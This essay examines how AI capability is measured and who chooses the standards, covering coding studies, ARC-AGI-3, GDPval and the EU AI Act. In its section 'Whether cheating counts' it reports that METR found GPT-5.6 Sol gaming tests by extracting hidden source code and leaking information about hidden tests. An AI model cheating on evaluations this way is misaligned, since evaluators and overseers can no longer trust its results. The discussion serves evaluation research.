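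One would expect these bottlenecks if AI capability is productive in Green's sense, since a faster programmer creates little extra value if her code then waits for review. A company in this position may gain more from hiring a reviewer than from buying a better model.

### Who gains most

Demirer and colleagues found that agents working alongside a programmer raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active quarter. But the least active developers had averaged only 0.4 commits a week, so they gained less than one extra commit a week, while the most active had averaged about 20.7 and gained nearly 13. Whether AI narrows or widens the gap between developers therefore depends on whether one compares percentages or numbers of commits.

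*Who is using AI to code?* (2026) finds that the benefits go to experienced, senior developers. It used a program to detect AI-written code in the work of about 160,000 developers and estimated that AI had raised their overall output by 3.6%. This doesn't necessarily contradict Demirer and colleagues, because someone who rarely posts code on a public site may still be an experienced programmer.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, engineers of different seniority gained similar amounts. Managers gained more, with an estimated increase of 86%, perhaps because AI let those who had mostly stopped writing code start again.

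The kind of code mattered more than the seniority of the engineer. The same AI tools raised output by 44% in parts of the company's software created since 2022, but by only 12% in older parts, where the increase wasn't statistically significant. He and his colleagues note that this fits METR's original result, since METR's developers also worked on mature projects. The newer parts also used more modern programming languages, so age may not be the only reason for the difference.

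### Whether the people in charge of a project would accept the code

Most coding benchmarks count a task as solved if the code passes automated tests. A program's maintainers may still reject that code, because they will have to read and change it for years. Some of METR's developers said that being allowed to use AI affected the quality of their code and how much documentation and testing they added. If a model's code passed the tests on 80% of tasks and maintainers accepted three quarters of that code, the project could use the code from only 60% of the tasks.

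Workplace results are mixed. He and colleagues found that pull requests labelled as AI-written were merged about as often as others, after allowing for author, month and size. But they took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge, and they attracted slightly more comments. He and colleagues also cite research in which projects accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's.

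Merge rates are only indirect evidence, because the standard for merging can change. At this company, a smaller share of pull requests got any human review by the end, so a steady merge rate may partly reflect easier approval. A better check would be to show maintainers code that had passed a benchmark's tests, without saying who wrote it, and ask whether they would merge it.

He and colleagues also cite evidence on what happens after code is merged. Some studies link AI-written code to growing complexity, but in one experiment, developers had no more trouble extending code that others had written with AI than code written without it.

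### Testing AI in ordinary use

When results vary this much between users and workplaces, it is hard to decide whether to buy a system. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, argue that evaluators should measure the differences between users, which they usually treat as noise. They call these differences "user entropy", which includes how people phrase questions, what they do with the answers, and when they give up on a tool. They propose large trials in which people use commercial AI systems for realistic tasks and describe how they used them.

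*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027), a paper from a 2026 conference, sets out a procedure for such evaluations. In its example, a school is considering a chatbot. Evaluators first ask teachers and parents about their concerns, one of which is that people might rely on the chatbot too much. The evaluators turn this concern into behaviour they can observe, such as whether teachers still check the chatbot's material before using it. They then watch people use the chatbot, report their findings to the school, and keep monitoring after the school adopts it.

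Both papers propose evaluations but don't yet show that they lead to better decisions. These evaluations would also cost much more than running a benchmark. But the medical trial gives a good reason to try them, since neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted what real people would do.

Measuring use in this way is compatible with the view that capabilities are stable properties of a model. Schwartz, Westling and colleagues themselves define a model's capabilities as what it can reliably do "given specified inputs and conditions", and treat the effects on people and organisations as something to measure in addition.

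### How much these results say about the model

A trial with real users can reveal weaknesses in a model that a benchmark misses. Some of the failures in these studies were the models' own, such as giving wrong DNA sequences, or opposite advice to two people with the same symptoms. Other failures came from users or workflows, such as when a patient ignores a correct diagnosis or a company has too few reviewers. People who think capability belongs to the model can rightly say that failures of this second kind don't make the model less capable.

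They can also say that the disappointing trials used old models, which is a strong argument against applying the medical results to current systems. Hong and colleagues likewise warn against using their results to estimate the worst that newer models could do. A newer model might ask patients better questions, for instance, but it would take another trial to find out.

The software studies give some direct evidence that better models bring more uplift. Demirer and colleagues studied developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The tool's effect on their commits fell and then levelled off over the following months, but rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5. People who had adopted autocomplete in 2022, when the model behind it didn't change, showed no such rise. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the later gains came mainly from better models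 rather than practice.

He and colleagues put more weight on practice, since developers' output rose as they used AI more. But they couldn't separate the effect of practice from that of new models, because the company's use of AI was growing quickly at the same time. When they tested a made-up release date, it seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones. Productive developers may also use AI more because they have more work to do. Demirer and colleagues' evidence is somewhat better on this question, though it can't rule out that practice helped too.

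A further reply is that agents will soon do the work alone, so it won't matter how well people use them. This is already partly true of programming, where some agents write code and submit pull requests by themselves. A person then reviews the code, so the delay moves to the review. The company that He and colleagues studied also automated much of the review, without an obvious fall in quality. If that continues to work, the gap between what a model can write and what a company can release may shrink.

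Removing people from other kinds of work will be harder. A patient has to notice her symptoms and decide whether to go to hospital, however good the advice is. In a laboratory without robots, someone has to handle the cells.

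## Who decides what counts as capable

Before anyone can score a model, someone has to decide which aids it may use, which methods count as cheating, which tasks matter and how well the model must do them. Measurement can show how much each choice changes the result, but not which choice to make.

Capability can be a matter of fact even though people choose how to test it, just as runners' times are facts even though people choose the length of the race. The comparison fits some AI tests better than others, because the people who score a model's work sometimes have to use judgement too.

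### Permitted aids

On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets every model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own context management, which has the same two memory settings that the company had turned on for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The two figures come from different reasoning settings, so the full results make a fairer comparison:

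| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With OpenAI's context management, the reasoning setting hardly affected Astra's score. Even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored higher than it did in the standard harness at maximum effort. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so the small differences in the right-hand column may be due to chance.

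ARC Prize values the lower figure because it wants to compare models on equal terms and believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It also worries that scores obtained with a harness measure the people who built it instead of the model. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper introducing the benchmark, describes a harness that researchers built after studying three of the public games. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. The paper concluded that official scores should use no harness, meaning that every model would get the same short prompt and no tools.

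OpenAI prefers the higher figure because, as it also argued in July, the settings behind it better match real-world use. A footnote to its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, adds that these settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. In July the company also argued that it trains its models to keep their private reasoning during a conversation, so a harness that discards this reasoning tests them under unfamiliar conditions.

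Comparing the model with people doesn't settle the matter. ARC Prize tries to give humans and AI the same procedure. Its human testers had no scratch pad or code interpreter, but they could remember what they had been planning a moment earlier. A defender of the higher score could say that keeping the model's reasoning only gives it the kind of memory every human tester already had.

The scoring rule includes further choices. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a actions, where a is at least h, the model's score for that level is

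(h/a)²

A model that finishes every level in twice the baseline number of actions therefore scores 25%, rather than the 50% it would score without the square. The baseline is the median among people who completed the level, so it leaves out those who gave up. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

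Another condition is how much a run may cost. ARC Prize's testing policy caps a run at $10,000, but all twelve of Astra's runs cost more than $17,000. Enforcing the cap would have prevented both published scores.

The reply about races works well here. ARC Prize publishes its testing code and replays of the games, so others can check what happened. Astra has a large lead even without OpenAI's settings, scoring 62.7% in the standard harness to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. But whether Astra has mastered the games depends on which settings are used, and more runs can't settle which settings people should care about.

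Whichever standard is chosen, changing it partway through a comparison can lead to a mistake. OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's figure came from the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out and says that the outlet had repeated the comparison itself. It also describes Fortune's finding that OpenAI changed five figures in the announcement after publication. One change raised Sol's score on a test of exploiting software flaws from 5.5% to 11.5% by using a reasoning level that customers can't buy. OpenAI told Fortune it was looking into reversing that change.

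### Whether cheating counts

Some models find a way to pass a test without doing the task. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, to get a better result. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

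METR then had to decide how to score these attempts. Suppose a model makes ten attempts, of which four succeed honestly, three succeed by cheating and three fail. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 4/7, or about 57%, if the evaluator discards those attempts. For Sol, the same choice produced these time horizons:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
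|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The range is so wide partly because the odds of success usually fall slowly as tasks get longer. If Sol's curve were as shallow as the one METR fitted to Claude Opus 4.5, raising its success rate on 11-hour tasks from 50% to about 87% would lengthen its horizon from 11.3 to 270 hours. Neither of the higher estimates is reliable, because both are far longer than the tasks METR has.

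The rules measure different things. An employer who wants the work done properly has good reason to count cheating as failure. But a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting cheating as failure can make a propensity to cheat look like a lack of ability. Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated avoids this problem, much as Harding and Sharadin set aside outputs that aren't attempts at the task. But it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

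Counting cheating as success makes sense when the question is what the model can achieve by any means. Extracting hidden source code takes ability, and a security evaluator would want to know about it. But it takes a different ability from the one needed to complete the assigned project, so 270 hours is a poor measure of how much software work Sol can do.

The reply about races is much weaker here because, although the transcripts are facts, METR has to decide which attempts broke the rules, and any cheating it misses counts as honest success. The rule also affects how Sol compares with other models. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, a horizon of 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR doesn't consider any of its three values a robust measurement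 of Sol's capabilities. It also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions might have produced better evidence.

### Which tasks count

The choice of tasks can make two models look almost equal or very different. In OpenAI's launch table, Astra scored 61.2 and Sol 60.9 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, but Astra scored eight times as high as Sol on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness. Evaluators therefore need a reason for choosing one set of tasks over another.

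Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, describe OpenAI's attempt to choose tasks by their economic weight. They started with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP. They then kept occupations in which at least 60% of the work was digital, after giving more weight to important and frequent tasks. GPT-4o decided which tasks counted as digital. From the remaining occupations in each sector, they chose those with the highest total pay, calculated as

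total pay = number of workers × average pay

The 44 occupations selected ranged from software developers to social workers. Experienced professionals wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. Other professionals compared the models' results with a human expert's without being told which was which.

Choosing occupations by total pay may build existing judgements about skill into the benchmark. The last occupation to qualify in health care and social assistance was medical secretaries, with total pay of $37.87 billion. To match that, a digital occupation would need about 541,000 workers if it paid $70,000 a year, or about 1.08 million if it paid $35,000. If, as Green argues, work can be badly paid partly because society undervalues the skill in it, that undervaluation also makes the work less likely to qualify for GDPval. Unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children,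 can't qualify at all.

This is an inference from reading the two works together, since Green writes about people's skills and Patwardhan and colleagues choose occupations for their economic importance. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses GDPval to compare the value of AI work with the energy it takes. It warns of a related problem, that using wages again to weight the results would give well-paid occupations extra influence, but it doesn't address whether the wages reflect the skill in the work.

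Wages also have a limited effect on GDPval. A large workforce can make up for low pay, and the list includes recreation workers and medical secretaries. Because Patwardhan and colleagues chose occupations within each sector, concierges qualified with total pay of only $1.80 billion. Low pay can keep an occupation off the list, but every listed occupation has the same number of tasks, even though registered nurses as a group earn about 180 times as much as concierges do.

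The requirement that tasks be digital may distort the picture of care work more than pay does. GDPval leaves out physical tasks and work that depends on extensive tacit knowledge or communication between people. A model could match nurses on their GDPval tasks without being able to calm a patient or turn one over in bed. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call the benchmark an initial cut of knowledge work.

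Selecting tasks this way doesn't change whose work is better on any one of them, so the reply about races holds to that extent. But GDPval's graders also judge style, format and relevance. Two experts grading the same work averaged about 71% on a measure where 100% is perfect agreement. The score therefore partly reflects professional taste, although averaging many graders makes it steadier.

### The pass mark

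Even when the tasks and graders are fixed, somebody has to decide how good the work must be. In GDPval, GPT-5, a leading model in 2025, produced better work than the human expert in 39.0% of comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review the GPT-5 work that had lost. They rated about 29% of it bad or catastrophic, and most of the rest acceptable but worse than the human expert's.

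At most 61% of GPT-5's work lost, since some comparisons were ties. If 29% of that was unusable, the unusable share of all its work was at most

0.61 × 0.29 ≈ 18%

GPT-5 could do 39% of the tasks if doing a task means beating an expert, and roughly 82% if it means producing acceptable work. A company that needs a rough first draft might reasonably use the lower standard. A hospital might care most about the outputs the experts rated catastrophic, which were roughly 3% of those that lost to an expert's work.

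Claims about speed depend on a similar choice. An expert took an average of 404 minutes per task, and GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast. But someone has to check the result, which took an average of 109 minutes. If the expert tries the model once and does the task herself when its work isn't better than hers, the expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's time, R is the time for review, w is the model's success rate and H is the expert's time. With M at about 4.5 minutes, this comes to 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes. Using GPT-5 then makes the expert only 1.12 times as fast. She would save more time if she accepted work that was merely good enough.

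### Thresholds in law and company policy

Legislators have to set a threshold for capabilities that vary by degree. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard rises as the best models improve, so a model could stop meeting it without losing any ability.

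Because capability is hard to measure, the EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would then use 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Trained on 17 trillion tokens, it would use about 1.02 × 10²⁵ and exceed the threshold, though the two models would probably be almost equally capable. The developer can argue that a model above the threshold doesn't pose a systemic risk, and the European Commission can change the threshold.

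The Commission can also designate a model that has equivalent capabilities or impact, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Some are technical, such as the number of parameters, the size of the dataset, benchmark results and, consistent with the system view, the tools the model can access. Others concern reach, such as the number of registered users. The Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once a developer has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union.

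The Act lets the Commission designate a model for its impact as well as its capabilities. The same weights could therefore move into the regulated class because more companies signed up, even though new customers don't make a model better at chemistry or programming. The amount of computation and the number of users don't depend on anyone's opinion of the model, so the reply about races holds for them. But they are only indirect evidence of what the model can do, and lawmakers decided how much each should matter.

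Under its policy for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI decided that Astra meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, even though the launched version refuses advanced requests such as writing a program to demonstrate that a flaw can be exploited. The company tested Astra without the safeguards it uses in its products. Without them, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.5% for Sol. In a newer version of the test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had previously reported.

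In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, OpenAI assigned the level based on Astra's absolute capabilities and then restricted the contextual capabilities of the public version. This is sensible when a threshold determines which safeguards a model needs. If refusals counted towards the level, adding a safeguard could move the model below the threshold that had made the safeguard necessary. But for a company that wants to demonstrate a flaw in its own software, the level matters less than the public version's refusal to help.

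The tests in this case strongly support the reply, because an attack on a program either works or doesn't. But OpenAI decided where to set the Critical threshold and applied it to its own model.

An outside evaluator can check such decisions, but only with enough access. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Because METR couldn't trust its time-horizon estimates for the model, it based this judgment on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR reports that this review didn't change its conclusions, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions that depended on non-public information. For that reason, METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.
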